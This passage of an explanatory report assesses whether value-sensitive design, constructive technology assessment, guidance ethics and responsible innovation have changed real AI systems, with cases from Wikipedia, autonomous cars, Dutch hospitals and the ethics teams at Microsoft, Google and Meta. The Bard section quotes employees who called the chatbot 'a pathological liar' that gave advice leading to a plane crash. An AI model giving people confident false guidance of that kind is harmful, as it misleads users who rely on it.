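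Zhu and colleagues ran an experiment with comparison groups, but it compared ways of treating newcomers and did not test the design method. That would have required a second tool, built without the method. The experiment compared newcomers' editing on the project's subject in the week before an invitation with the week after. Among experienced newcomers who suited a project but were not contacted, this activity fell by 62%. Among those whom an organiser had invited, it fell by only 19%. Standard invitations from the lead researcher made no measurable difference. This difference between the two kinds of invitation is weak support for the organisers' objection to automatic ones, because the organisers chose whom to invite and, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, may have picked the keenest people.

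The method changed who received an invitation but did not make the invitation useful to the beginners it was meant to help. Organisers invited 32% of the beginners the tool recommended and 34% of the experienced newcomers, so the separate rankings gave both groups a similar chance. The invited beginners then edited no more than beginners who received no invitation. One wrote back that the project page was impossible to find.

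The technology was also simple. The most successful ranking only counted edits, and organisers invited 47% of the people it suggested, compared with 16% to 28% for the other rankings. Organisers could understand that rule and challenge it. Two of the other rankings still confused some organisers, and Zhu and colleagues list explaining algorithms to stakeholders among the main difficulties of their method.

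Chen and Zhu (2018), in *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design*, met a related problem when they applied VSD to the software that schools and universities use to analyse student data. One of their two cases counts as level 1 because they examined an existing tool and found several value conflicts that its designers could consider in later versions. They also concede that matching many human values to many possible algorithms is difficult and takes technical expertise that some stakeholders lack.

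### A car approaching a hidden crosswalk

The Wikipedia tool turned organisers' wishes into rules that they could read. An automated car has to balance competing values many times a second, so its designers must express them as numbers. Engineers at Stanford University tried this for a car approaching a pedestrian crosswalk partly hidden from its sensors, for example by a parked van. They used a modified form of VSD and started from three values: safety, legality and mobility (Thornton, Lewis and colleagues, 2018, *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*).

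The car's sensors cannot detect whether someone is about to step out, so its software estimates how likely it is that a pedestrian is crossing and updates this estimate, called a belief, with each new reading. The engineers modelled the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical method for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. The designers give each action in each situation a penalty or a reward. An algorithm then works backwards from later decisions to earlier ones to find, for every possible belief, how hard the car should brake or accelerate to get the best result on average.

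Values enter through the costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the designers put a cost of 900 on endangering a pedestrian, 100 on failing to give way as the law requires, and 5 on the delay from slowing down. If *p* is the probability that someone is crossing, then:

- **keeping speed** costs (900 + 100) × *p* on average;
- **slowing down** costs 5, whether or not anyone is there.

The car should slow down whenever 1,000 × *p* is greater than 5, or when the chance of a pedestrian is above one in 200. If the designers care more about mobility and raise the penalty for delay to 20, the car keeps its speed until the chance reaches one in 50. They may never have discussed what risk to a pedestrian is acceptable, but they set that risk when they chose these numbers. The real problem is harder because the car makes many decisions in a row, and slowing down now also gives its sensors more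 time to see.

*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) describes a car whose speed depends on how uncertain the road ahead is, and the result adjusts the speed plan that a separate steering controller follows. Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), connects the mathematics to moral philosophy. It likens an ethics of duty to a fixed rule and an ethics of consequences to a mathematical cost. Thornton draws on virtue ethics, which concerns good character, to help choose how much weight each aim should get.

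The thesis also tests a steering controller on a two-lane road where an obstacle blocks the car's lane and a double yellow line forbids overtaking. If the designers treat the line as an absolute rule, the car has to wait behind the obstacle, but if they only penalize crossing it, the car can go round when the other lane is clear. Most human drivers would probably go round too, but an engineer has to decide in advance how much weight to give the law.

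The crosswalk controller is a level 2 case. The engineers ran it in real time on an experimental car, but on a closed course. The thesis presents two rounds of VSD, while the conference paper covers only the first. Cociancig and Heuer list the project among those whose teams refined a prototype after feedback from users. VSD's contribution is harder to judge. Any engineer designing for a crosswalk would have to balance safety against delay and would soon have to consider traffic law. VSD made the engineers state how each value connects to the algorithm, which gives critics something definite to challenge, but the engineers might have reached similar costs in the algorithm without it.

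There is also little sign that the car industry adopted this way of working. Seven years later, *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (AIhub, 2025) said that automated systems were still not designed to take explicit account of conflicts between values, such as when a car must either damage property or injure a dog. It said designers typically optimise such systems for safety and efficiency. The researchers were introducing their own approach, "conflict-sensitive design", so they had a reason to stress the gap, but they could hardly have described the problem this way if explicit handling of values had become normal practice.

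### Dementia and the end of life

Health projects raise harder conflicts. Long and colleagues describe two projects whose designers faced such conflicts before finishing the product. In Denmark, Cenci and colleagues used VSD to help design a smartphone app that tracks people with dementia. The app analyses where a person is and when, and checks in real time for unusual movements, which might mean the person is lost. This may reassure the family, but the person with dementia may not want to be tracked on a walk to the shops.

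The project involved 41 people, including citizens with dementia, relatives, volunteers, health workers, local officials and data scientists. In a series of workshops, they discussed safety, privacy and social support, and tried to resolve conflicts among these values. It is important that people with dementia took part themselves, because designers often hear about them only from relatives or carers. In their summary, Long and colleagues describe the outcome as a set of values to guide the app and do not mention any feature that the workshops changed, so the case is at level 1. A record that the team reduced the tracking after a workshop, for example, would raise it to level 2.

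The second project concerned advance care planning, in which patients talk with clinicians about the treatment they would want if they became seriously ill. Cagliero and colleagues studied a machine-learning tool that estimates a patient's risk of dying, so that clinicians can see who might need this conversation soon. They interviewed 17 patients, clinicians and designers about the tool and looked for "values collisions", points where one group's concerns conflicted with another's. They found five, including disagreements over who should see the prediction and how the tool should fit into end-of-life care.

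The design team changed its priorities as a result. It decided to examine other ways of fitting the tool into clinical work and to make clear that the prediction was only for identifying patients who needed a planning conversation. The second change protects patients, since a hospital could use the same prediction to ration treatment. The third priority was to shield the continuing research from scrutiny on social media, and it is less clear whose values that served.

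That is a level 2 result, but it has two weaknesses as evidence for VSD. The researchers used the collisions approach, which Long and colleagues classify with VSD methods, so the result supports VSD itself only indirectly. Also, all three priorities concern how people would use, describe or discuss the tool, and would leave its predictions unchanged. That may have been the right place to act in this project, because an accurate estimate of someone's risk of death can still do harm if the wrong person sees it.

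The influence of VSD can be easier to trace when researchers use it while a system is still being developed. *What Makes a Good Home-Based Nocturnal Seizure Detector* describes a "parallel ethics study", in which researchers used VSD while others were developing a device to detect epileptic seizures at night. The study aimed to start discussion of the values that design choices might affect, though discussion alone would not change the device. Researchers working alongside developers can record what the developers intend before a discussion and what they do afterwards, much as Fisher did in the Colorado laboratory.

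### Products that papers miss

All the reviews count publications, so they would miss a company that used VSD and published nothing. They therefore cannot show how much influence VSD has had in industry.

Cociancig and Heuer's search ends with studies from 2024, before much of the present generation of AI products existed, so the one paper on generative AI that it found does not show what developers did in 2025 or 2026. Some newer research also combines methods, which may make it impossible to credit even a well-documented change to one of them. *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons*, for example, uses both VSD and responsible research and innovation.

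Most papers also end too early to show long-term effects. Researchers usually publish once they have a design or the results of a short trial, and then the grant ends or the doctoral student leaves. Winkler and Spiekermann called for examples of good practice whose long-term effects have been evaluated. For the Wikipedia tool, that would mean finding out whether organisers kept using it after the researchers stopped sending recommendations, and whether later developers kept the separate ranking of beginners or removed it as an unnecessary complication.

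Industry has a formal process that could leave better records. In 2021 the IEEE, an international professional association of engineers, published IEEE 7000, a standard for dealing with ethical concerns during system design. Spiekermann helped develop it, and its supporters call the associated method value-based engineering. A team following the standard first describes the system and the setting in which people will use it. The team then asks stakeholders which values are at stake, ranks them, and turns them into requirements that engineers can build and test. This process resembles Van de Poel's value hierarchy but gives more instructions about who must do what and which documents they must keep.

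IEEE 7000 applies to many kinds of system, so a company's use of it doesn't necessarily show that an AI system changed. Conformity with the standard is also evidence about the design process, so it would not be enough on its own to place an AI product at level 3.

The standard's value register, which links each requirement to the value behind it, may be its most useful source of evidence. If the company behind the medication reminder kept one, an entry might require the app to stop messaging the daughter within one minute of her removal from the list, and give her father's privacy as the reason. If the company's earlier specification had allowed a day, an outsider could see that the requirement had changed and ask the engineers why. If it had already required one minute, the register would only have added a moral explanation to an existing feature.

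## Have constructive technology assessment and responsible innovation changed publicly funded AI?

CTA and RRI have had little visible effect on publicly funded AI systems, even though both grew out of public research policy and so should suit such work. Dutch organisations have held more than a hundred workshops of a kind closely related to CTA, several of them about AI, but there is no known record of one changing an AI system. The Human Brain Project, a European research programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, included work on ethics from the start, and the best-documented results of that work are procedures. The clearest design change was a shutter on a hospital camera, and it came from a project that did not call its work CTA or RRI.

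### What AI practitioners make of CTA

In the German dissertation *Menschzentrierte KI-Gestaltung* (human-centred AI design), Vetter (2025) directly compares CTA and VSD as sources of ideas for AI. Vetter first analysed how the two methods describe the people involved in a technology, then asked nine people who build AI systems or manage their development to judge the methods. They worked for companies based in Germany, in fields such as robotics, IT security and food retail. Each received a three-page storyboard, with one illustrated page on CTA and one on VSD. VSD has too many techniques for a single page, so each person saw only one of three: stakeholder analysis, value dams and flows, or prototypes built around values. Because the participants judged only short descriptions, their opinions cannot show how either method performs in a real project.

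Most of them preferred VSD because it is organised around projects, as their own work is. With CTA, they were unsure how many organisations they would have to analyse and whether one workshop would be enough. One found the CTA workshops interesting but expensive, and liked VSD because a team could use it without holding meetings that are "cumbersome or very difficult to organize". Another said CTA involved a lot of talk and predicted that two or three confident people would dominate any large workshop.

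The same person's more serious complaint was that a CTA workshop would broaden the team's view of its project, but the method gives little help in working out what that means for the technology. The practitioner from food retail thought the method lacked a feedback loop, in which the team tries out ideas from a workshop and compares the results with its scenarios. Without some such step, a workshop's conclusions are likely to remain recommendations on paper (level 1).

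The practitioners did see value in CTA. The one from food retail thought it would help a team to step back from a single business process and consider, for example, how AI-set prices would affect shoppers as well as the shop. Meeting someone the product might harm could also lead a product manager to a better solution. But several doubted they would ever have the time. One said that clients want results from the first day. Another asked what incentive a company in a competitive market would have to use such methods, and whether there were any success stories from outside research. For CTA in AI, such stories are hard to find.

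In Vetter's assessment, CTA can help developers consider people they tend to forget, especially those who are affected by a system without taking part in its design, and those who oppose it altogether. It also encourages developers to think about longer periods and longer chains of cause and effect. VSD's techniques are closer to designers' daily work. Neither helps much with budgets and deadlines, and neither covers the roles specific to AI projects, because both are meant for all kinds of technology.

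Vetter is especially critical of CTA. Nobody has modernised it since the mid-2010s, and technology assessment researchers now cite it occasionally, mostly to claim that they can contribute to design. CTA's organisers also stay as far as they can from the design work, which Vetter considers a poor fit with AI projects, where someone has to take responsibility for decisions under time pressure.

Several practitioners complained that the methods were too rigid for teams that work in short cycles. This criticism may have been unfair, because Vetter suspects that the storyboards gave this impression by showing the steps in a straight line, and CTA allows organisers to repeat workshops. The judgement that CTA has stopped developing is better supported, because it rests on Vetter's study of the literature rather than on nine interviews. That lack of development would also help explain why CTA exercises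 on AI are so scarce.

### Guidance ethics in Dutch hospitals

In the Netherlands, where CTA began, a related method called guidance ethics (*begeleidingsethiek*) is in regular use. Verbeek and Tijink (2019) describe it in *Aanpak begeleidingsethiek*, a short book whose four cases include AI in psychiatric care. Peter-Paul Verbeek is a philosopher of technology, and Daniël Tijink works for ECP, a Dutch platform where government, business and civil society discuss digital technology. The method starts from the idea that people and technology have always shaped each other. According to ECP's *Guidance ethics approach*, this makes the usual question of whether to accept a technology less important than how to live with it responsibly.

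Like CTA, guidance ethics brings developers, users and other affected people into one discussion. It is narrower, since a session normally deals with one application in one organisation. It is also a separate method, so its results cannot be attributed to CTA.

A session lasts about half a day. Someone first explains the technology and where people will use it. The participants then list everyone it involves or affects, followed by its good and bad effects, and the moderators identify the values behind those effects. Finally, small groups propose actions aimed at the technology, its surroundings or its users' behaviour. Moderators explain these three kinds of action with the example of a car (Siebelink, van Dam and colleagues, 2024, *Action Opportunities to Pursue Responsible Digital Care for People With Intellectual Disabilities*). To make driving safer, engineers can fit seat belts, the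 authorities can install traffic lights, and drivers can take lessons. Only the seat belts change the car, so a session can follow the method fully without leading to any change in the algorithm.

*Aanpak begeleidingsethiek*, a slide presentation by Tijink (2024), reports more than a hundred sessions by October 2024. The police discussed facial recognition and number-plate recognition, and hospitals discussed generative AI and a model for predicting strokes and heart attacks. Public bodies paid for some of this work. For example, the health ministry's programme on AI commissioned a session on a home-monitoring system at Leiden's university hospital, which ECP wrote up in *Verslag van de workshop The Box en AI* (2020). Tijink lists the subjects of the sessions but not their outcomes.

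In one of the hospital sessions, in December 2020, eleven people met online for three hours to discuss an algorithm that the Jeroen Bosch Hospital was developing with another Dutch hospital, Radboudumc. The algorithm predicts how long a patient will need a bed after a planned operation. It uses information already in the patient's record, such as other illnesses, the length of the operation, the surgeon's experience and any help available at home. Jeroen Bosch hoped to plan its beds better and leave fewer of them empty.

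According to ECP's *Verslag werksessie 'Voorspellen postoperatieve ligduur'* (2021), the participants worried that staff would come to treat a predicted length of stay as an expectation and no longer feel free to keep a patient longer. They also worried that early-career surgeons might get fewer chances to operate and that the hospital might turn away patients likely to need a long stay. They suggested showing the prediction's margin of error, perhaps with a staff check. They also proposed periodically running test cases through the system, using the data only for planning, and leaving some slack in the bed schedule.

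Some of these suggestions would be easy to build. For example, a screen could show "four days, plus or minus two" instead of "four days", which would leave a nurse more room for judgement. ECP presents the suggestions as options, and the preface mentions that the participants could take up some of them immediately, without identifying which. But ECP does not record that the hospital adopted any of them, so this case is at level 1.

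The COVID-19 epidemic also kept care staff away from the session, and most participants had a background in IT, AI or project management. The list of names includes hospital physicists, project leaders and consultants, but no patient, nurse or surgeon. In the preface, ECP nevertheless calls the contribution of clients, relatives and care professionals invaluable.

This may be standard wording. ECP's *Verslag workshop Aanpak Begeleidingsethiek* (2022) is a blank form for reports on such sessions, with spaces for the organisation, the effects and the values, but its closing paragraph already states that the participants gained many new insights and that the workshop was a success. The earlier hospital report contains nearly the same sentence about new insights. Moderators can rewrite the form, and the participants may well have enjoyed themselves, but their satisfaction is not evidence that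 anything changed.

The hospital participants particularly liked the positive tone. They felt that focusing on the application's purpose had kept them from getting stuck on "fatal flaws", and one said the session invited them to think about how to make it succeed. A project team will naturally like this approach, but some flaws are fatal, and Schot expected CTA to question the demands behind a technology as well as the ways of meeting them.

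Other sessions produced longer lists of suggestions. In 2022, Siebelink and colleagues studied three workshops on care technology for people with intellectual disabilities, in which 26 participants named 232 effects and proposed 156 actions. The products discussed were a cooking app, an app for managing stress, and SARA, a social robot that offers games, music and exercises. Only SARA comes close to AI. None of the six people who discussed it had an intellectual disability or represented someone who did. Siebelink and colleagues conclude that the organisations still need to develop the proposals and put them into practice, so this is also level 1.

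Researchers in Amsterdam tied their sessions more closely to the development of a model. Their project, LEAPfROG, uses patient records to make medicines safer for people with several chronic diseases. *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* (Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2026) describes two workshops, with 17 and 13 participants, timed to match the project's main phases. The researchers recruited patients through the national kidney patients' association and offered them an introductory meeting beforehand. The second workshop was about a model meant to help doctors judge whether a drug caused a patient's sudden kidney damage, and to explain the reasons. The researchers also want to use the results to train later models that predict who is at risk, so catching a mistake at this stage would help.

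Medical records can lose their context when developers reuse them, a danger raised in both the workshops and the research literature. A doctor writes a note to treat a patient and leaves out much that a colleague would already know. Maris and colleagues therefore stress that developers should define clearly what they are reusing the data for. They also report that, after the first workshop covered much the same ground as their early reading, they shifted their literature review from the reuse of patient records in general to their reuse with AI. This changed the ethics study, but for the model they offer recommendations, which puts the case at level 1 unless the developers can show that they acted on them.

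Two searches for CTA exercises on AI systems and four for guidance ethics found no record of a system that changed because of either method. Six searches are not many, and they did not cover preprint servers, where much AI research first appears. A hospital that added a margin of error to a screen would also have little reason to publish the change. There may well be a case at level 2 or 3 that these searches missed.

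### A shutter on a hospital camera

The Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven has tested a camera that monitors patients, most of whom are recovering from open-heart surgery. Its software estimates heart rate from slight changes in the colour of the face as blood pulses through it, and breathing rate from movements of the chest. The system is meant to warn nurses when a patient starts to deteriorate. Nurses on the ward take such measurements by hand three times a day, so they can miss a decline that begins between rounds.

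Gardenier, Cramer and van Est (2025), in *Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain*, report that nurses' feedback directly influenced the camera's design, giving the example of a manual shutter that allows privacy whenever a nurse or patient wants it. This is a level 2 result because the camera was still on trial. The evidence that the nurses caused the change is reasonably good, since the account links a particular feature to their feedback. However, the account comes from people close to the project, and the project's own clinical researcher helped conduct the interviews.

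Neither CTA nor RRI can be credited with the shutter. Rinie van Est works at the Rathenau Institute, where CTA took shape, but the camera's developers followed a user-centred method designed for digital health care. Their funder did set a condition of the kind RRI favours, requiring a committee of users, including nurses, to meet regularly and discuss the project. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because the team also included a research nurse and collected users' opinions through questionnaires and panels, and might have heard about privacy without the committee.

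The shutter changed the camera but not its AI. Eleven nurses also described a problem that a shutter cannot solve. If the camera takes over the measuring, a patient who asks for nothing may see much less of the nurses. When nurses take measurements by hand, they visit every bed three times a day, and during those visits they chat with patients, reassure them and notice how they look. They rely on these impressions as well as the measurements to judge a patient's condition.

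The hospital could keep the visits in the daily schedule, but this would use up some of the time the camera is supposed to save. CTA was intended for this kind of problem, in which a technical choice is also a choice about how people work. Most of the nurses had never helped develop technology before.

### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project was a much larger test of RRI. Its researchers came from many disciplines and worked on subjects ranging from animal experiments to the possibility of conscious machines. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics* (Aicardi, Akintoye and colleagues, 2020) describes the four parts of the project's ethics programme: technology foresight, philosophical reflection, public engagement and ethics support. The programme followed a version of RRI that asks researchers to anticipate, reflect, engage and act. This version came from the British research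 council that had put the SPICE balloon through a stage gate.

The project's work on neurorobotics was close to AI. Neurorobotics researchers connect a model of part of the brain to a physical or simulated robot. The model receives data from the robot's sensors and controls its movement, which changes what the sensors detect next. Neuroscientists can use this to study how a brain model behaves when it has a body. They might, for example, trace a movement problem in Parkinson's disease to particular circuits, and perhaps use fewer laboratory animals. Engineers hope for robots that move less stiffly and cope better with unfamiliar surroundings.

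Aicardi and colleagues include neurorobotics researchers and members of the ethics programme. They chose an early-stage technology because there was still time to influence it. One of their main concerns was dual use, meaning that someone could turn civilian research to military or other harmful purposes. The project made its tools open to outsiders, easy to adapt and suitable for automation, which would help someone designing a weapon as well as a scientist designing an artificial limb.

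The project's ethics division responded with a formal opinion on research with political, security, intelligence or military uses. The opinion took a broader approach than the European Union's own policy for Horizon 2020, and drew on an American concept developed to prevent the malicious use of life science. This is substantial governance for a research project, but it is only level 1 evidence of influence on the robots or their software, because an opinion is a recommendation. The case would have reached level 2 or 3 if the programmers had responded by removing a function from the neurorobotics tools or asking users to state their purpose before downloading them. Aicardi and colleagues describe the issues and the procedures for handling them more fully than they describe any such decision.

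Changes to data governance should be considered separately for the same reason. The project developed "responsibility by design", which meant building RRI into EBRAINS, the digital infrastructure for brain research that it left behind. This was a sensible aim because, unlike an ethics programme, an infrastructure can continue after its grant ends. Rules about who may upload or download brain data could count as level 3, because scientists use the infrastructure. But a research group could follow all of these rules without changing the model it had planned to build.

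The European Union's definition of RRI may have encouraged this emphasis on procedure. In Horizon 2020, it concentrated on ethics, governance, open access, science education, public engagement and gender equality. A project can make progress on all six of these worthwhile aims without changing any code. For example, it can make its papers free to read, appoint more women and send its scientists into schools.

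It is also hard to tell what the ethics programme changed, because it was there from the beginning, so there is no earlier period without it for comparison. People who worked in the project also wrote most of the evaluations. Aicardi and colleagues look for gaps in the project's arrangements for identifying and dealing with ethical problems, but a project could have excellent arrangements that its engineers seldom needed to act on.

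Fisher's much smaller experiment in Colorado is more informative on this point. A similar record of individual decisions in the project's neurorobotics laboratories would probably show more about RRI's influence than another general account of the programme.

### Ethics statements before and after the research

Stanford University has tried a simpler arrangement, the Ethics and Society Review. Applicants to an AI grant programme must write an ethics statement describing the harm their project might do to society and how they intend to reduce it. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and can ask for changes before the university releases the money. Stanford is a private university and did not present the scheme as RRI, but a public funder could easily copy it.

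Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who created the review, reported in 2021 that some of the researchers said it had influenced the design of their projects. That places it at level 2. The evidence is what the researchers told the people who ran the scheme, and applicants who want another grant have a reason to praise it. Proposals from before and after the panel's comments would be better evidence, because an outsider could compare them and see whether a team had, for instance, replaced a dataset or only added a paragraph about fairness.

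The review's main strength is that it happens before researchers do the work, while they still need something from the funder. The panel that delayed the SPICE balloon had the same advantage.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, acted much later in the process. In 2020 it required authors to discuss the broader impact of their research in their submissions. By then they had usually trained their models and run their experiments, so the statement could hardly affect the design of the work it described. It might have persuaded someone to withhold code or choose a different next project, but the requirement itself produced only text, which is level 1. The following year the organisers replaced this requirement with a checklist, in which authors indicate, among other things, whether they have discussed possible harm to society.

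## What happened when AI companies set up such teams?

Microsoft, Google and Meta each set up a team to deal with ethical problems in their products before release. Between 2022 and 2024, Microsoft and Meta closed their teams and Google split up its own. Microsoft's team based a game on VSD, and another group at Google ran workshops that drew on RRI, but neither has published an example of an AI system that changed as a result. The clearest product change came from Meta's team, which advised against a search filter in a dating service, but the filter was not AI. Much of the evidence comes from former employees, who may overstate how much their team mattered, and from company spokespeople, who rarely give details.

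### A card game at Microsoft

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, part of the company's AI organisation, had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote rules and principles for the whole company. Former employees quoted in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* recalled that people read those principles and did not know how to apply them. The Ethics and Society team explained how, and wrote rules for matters the existing ones did not cover. In terms of the value hierarchy, the team helped engineers turn the office's values into requirements.

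The team also made the clearest use of VSD inside one of these companies. *Judgment Call the Game* (Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy, 2019) combined VSD with design fiction, which uses invented stories and objects to think about a technology. Microsoft published the game as part of a "responsible innovation toolkit".

Players pick a product, or invent one, and list the people it concerns. Everyday Ethics' *Judgment Call The Game*, a guide to the method, includes direct, indirect and excluded stakeholders, so players must also consider people the product leaves out. Each player draws a stakeholder, one of Microsoft's ethical principles and a rating, then writes a review of the product as that person. An engineer who is proud of the medication reminder might draw the doctor's receptionist, accountability and one star, and have to complain about a daughter who telephones whenever her father misses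 a tablet.

The game covers only part of VSD's conceptual investigation and none of the empirical one, because players imagine the receptionist instead of talking to one. The principles on the cards are Microsoft's, and a real receptionist might care about something else. Platformer describes how the game was meant to help designers discuss harms during development but does not name a product that changed because of it, so on that evidence the game is at level 1.

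### The memo on Bing Image Creator

In 2022 the team turned to the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products. One of the first of these products was Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written descriptions. In tests, the team found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". It warned in a memo that this could harm artists financially and bring Microsoft bad publicity. It also doubted that many artists had agreed to let developers train on their work, and objected to OpenAI's new terms, which gave users full ownership of the images they made.

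The team suggested several remedies. Microsoft could block prompts that named living artists, or create a marketplace that offered an artist's work to anyone who searched for the artist's name. The marketplace would have been a new business, but the block was the kind of requirement that belongs at the bottom of a value hierarchy, because an engineer could test it by entering a list of names and checking that the tool refused them. Even with the block, a user could still have described a painter's style without naming the painter.

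Microsoft launched the tool in a handful of countries in October 2022. Employees told Platformer that the company had adopted neither of these proposals. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible AI team. Both accounts may be true, since Microsoft could have made other changes. If it had specified those changes, the memo could count as a level 3 case, supported by a document from before the launch. But outsiders can confirm only the recommendations, which are level 1. Platformer also does not connect the memo with VSD, so even a confirmed change would be evidence for having such a team but little evidence for the method.

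That same month, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told the team that the pressure from chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly was "very very high". Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting. When one employee asked him to reconsider, Montgomery declined, but said the team was "evolving" and would not disappear, because more of its work would move into the groups that build products. Most of its members moved elsewhere in the company. On 6 March 2023, during a round of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees, Microsoft told the remaining members on a video call that it was closing the team.

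Microsoft told Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for its AI principles, in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. In a second statement, reported in Gizmodo's *Microsoft Scraps Entire Ethical AI Team Amid AI Boom*, the company said that the office had grown and that its work included reviewing sensitive uses of AI. The office therefore does more than write principles. But Microsoft did not explain in either statement who would now do the translating that former employees described, and one former employee thought the closure left a gap in the design of whole products.

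### Moral imagination at Google

Google's "moral imagination" workshops have the most explicit link to RRI. Lange, Keeling and colleagues say in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023) that they expand on the work of Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten and on Fisher's midstream modulation. By then they had held more than 50 workshops in two years with research and product teams at Google. Moral imagination, a term from business ethics, means recognising that one's own view of a decision is limited and picturing other views that reveal new options.

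Lange and colleagues base their case for the workshops on how Google works. Its engineering teams have a lot of freedom, and often define a problem and develop a solution before senior managers see it. Review boards mostly come in later, after the team has made many design choices. Ethics courses reach people earlier, but an engineer who leaves one worried may not know how to persuade colleagues. Several members of a team can even share a doubt while each assumes that nobody else has it. Lange and colleagues therefore work with a whole team at once, usually at an early stage, and try to get its members to treat ethical questions as part of their job.

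The workshops have four steps. In the first, participants describe the values behind their work and what the world would look like if everyone used their technology. They agree on what those values mean for the project and note where the values conflict.

The second step is meant to make the team question this picture. Facilitators write a scenario about the team's own technology five or ten years in the future, ending on a cliffhanger. Participants play roles and argue against each other. In another exercise they use the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people judge an arrangement without knowing what place they will have in it. They may also go through a list of types of harm and think of ways their product could cause each one.

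In the third step, facilitators introduce moral theories as different ways of looking at a problem, partly because, in their experience, engineers tend to judge choices only by results. The team then tries to agree on how to resolve one of the conflicts it has found. Finally, participants and facilitators write "responsibility objectives". These can go into the team's formal goals or its product requirements document, which describes what the team plans to build.

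The last step addresses a complaint from practitioners in Vetter's study that CTA gave them little help in turning a workshop's conclusions into technology. It would also let an outsider trace a change from discussion to product if a requirement first appeared in the document after a workshop and engineers then built it.

Lange and colleagues give no such example. They say they mainly want to make a conceptual case for the approach and are studying its efficacy "in other work". They call the early results encouraging but don't report them, and they do not appear to have published that study since. The workshops are therefore at level 1. In any case, the study was meant to examine whether the workshops changed Google's ethical culture, which is closer to Schot's interest in learning than to a test of whether products changed. Lange and colleagues all worked at Google, and some of them had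 created the programme.

The workshops are also narrower than RRI because the participants come from the engineering team, whereas Stilgoe and colleagues wanted outsiders to help frame the project. Participants do consider the needs of different groups and list the perspectives they are missing. But an engineer behind the veil of ignorance who imagines being a patient with a failing memory will probably assume that the patient thinks much as an engineer does.

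### The review of Bard

Google also had a Responsible Innovation team with a different job, which was to check products against the company's AI Principles. Jen Gennai, who had helped to write the principles, founded the team in 2018. Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* lists ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice among its members' specialities. The team had about 30 people, according to BTW Media, and OODA Loop's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* reports that it carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023. Despite the team's name, these accounts do not connect its reviews with RRI as a research framework, so the reviews count as a company practice that resembles RRI.

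One of the products it reviewed was Bard, the chatbot that Google released in March 2023 to compete with ChatGPT. Google had asked employees to try it before the release. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in Insurance Journal, quotes some of their reactions. One called Bard "a pathological liar". Another asked it how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would have led to a crash. In February, an employee wrote to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", and many colleagues agreed.

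Bloomberg also reported that a risk evaluation had found that Bard could cause harm and was not ready, and that Gennai overruled it (relayed by Digital Trends and 9to5Google). Gennai denied making the decision alone. Gennai also defended the decision in Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, saying that Bard was a preview and that previews did not typically go through those review steps. An anonymous Google source rejected that explanation. Google said it was continuing to invest in the teams that apply its principles.

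The evaluators found that Bard was not ready, and Google released it with a notice that it might display inaccurate information. Many outlets repeat the claim that the evaluators were overruled, but they all took it from Bloomberg, so the repetition is not additional evidence. Still, in the answers these outlets report, Gennai addresses who made the decision and which steps applied to a preview, but does not dispute that an unfavourable evaluation existed.

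The evaluation is a level 1 case because Google did not follow it. The review may have improved Bard in smaller ways, perhaps by prompting the notice, but none of these reports says so. According to Futurism, two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews at Google were almost entirely voluntary outside sensitive areas such as biometrics. If so, the reviewers had much less power than the panel that delayed the SPICE balloon.

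### Meta and the dating filter

Meta's Responsible Innovation team was also set up in 2018. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) describes a team of around two dozen people, including engineers and ethics experts, that helped product teams find and deal with possible harms to society. It consulted users, academics and privacy specialists from outside the company, which is more than the Google workshops seem to have done.

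Its best-known advice was about Facebook Dating. According to PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking are we the baddies*, the team advised against letting people filter possible partners by race, and the service did not offer the filter. Van de Poel had this kind of case in mind when he objected to designers who simply collect preferences, since some users would surely have wanted the filter.

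The outcome reached a service that people use, so it fits level 3. The evidence that the team caused it is weaker. Neowin's *Facebook dismantles its ‘Responsible Innovation' team, but will remain 'safe and ethical'* says only that the team was reportedly involved in the decision, and both outlets rely on the same Wall Street Journal report. Other people at Meta may also have opposed the filter. The filter was also a search control, not an AI system. Without such a filter, an algorithm that suggests matches on a dating service can still learn a user's racial preferences from the profiles that person chooses.

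Meta disbanded the team in September 2022, while it was cutting costs after its first fall in revenue as a public company. It reassigned most of the team's members but did not guarantee everyone a job. A spokesman, Eric Porterfield, said the work was "more of a priority than ever, not less" and that more people were doing it within product teams than two years before (APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*). The team's leader, Zvika Krieger, had left earlier that year (Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'*).

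Meta had made a similar change that June, when it moved its Responsible AI organisation into a team called Social Impact. When it announced the wider reorganisation, Meta (2022) explained that its central AI organisation had found it hard to work as closely with product groups as it wanted.

Microsoft and Meta gave much the same defence, that specialists can do more inside the teams that build the products. Fisher's work inside the Colorado laboratory lends this some support. But an ethics specialist in a product team may well have to report to someone in charge of a product launch, which Fisher did not have to do.

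### AlphaFold

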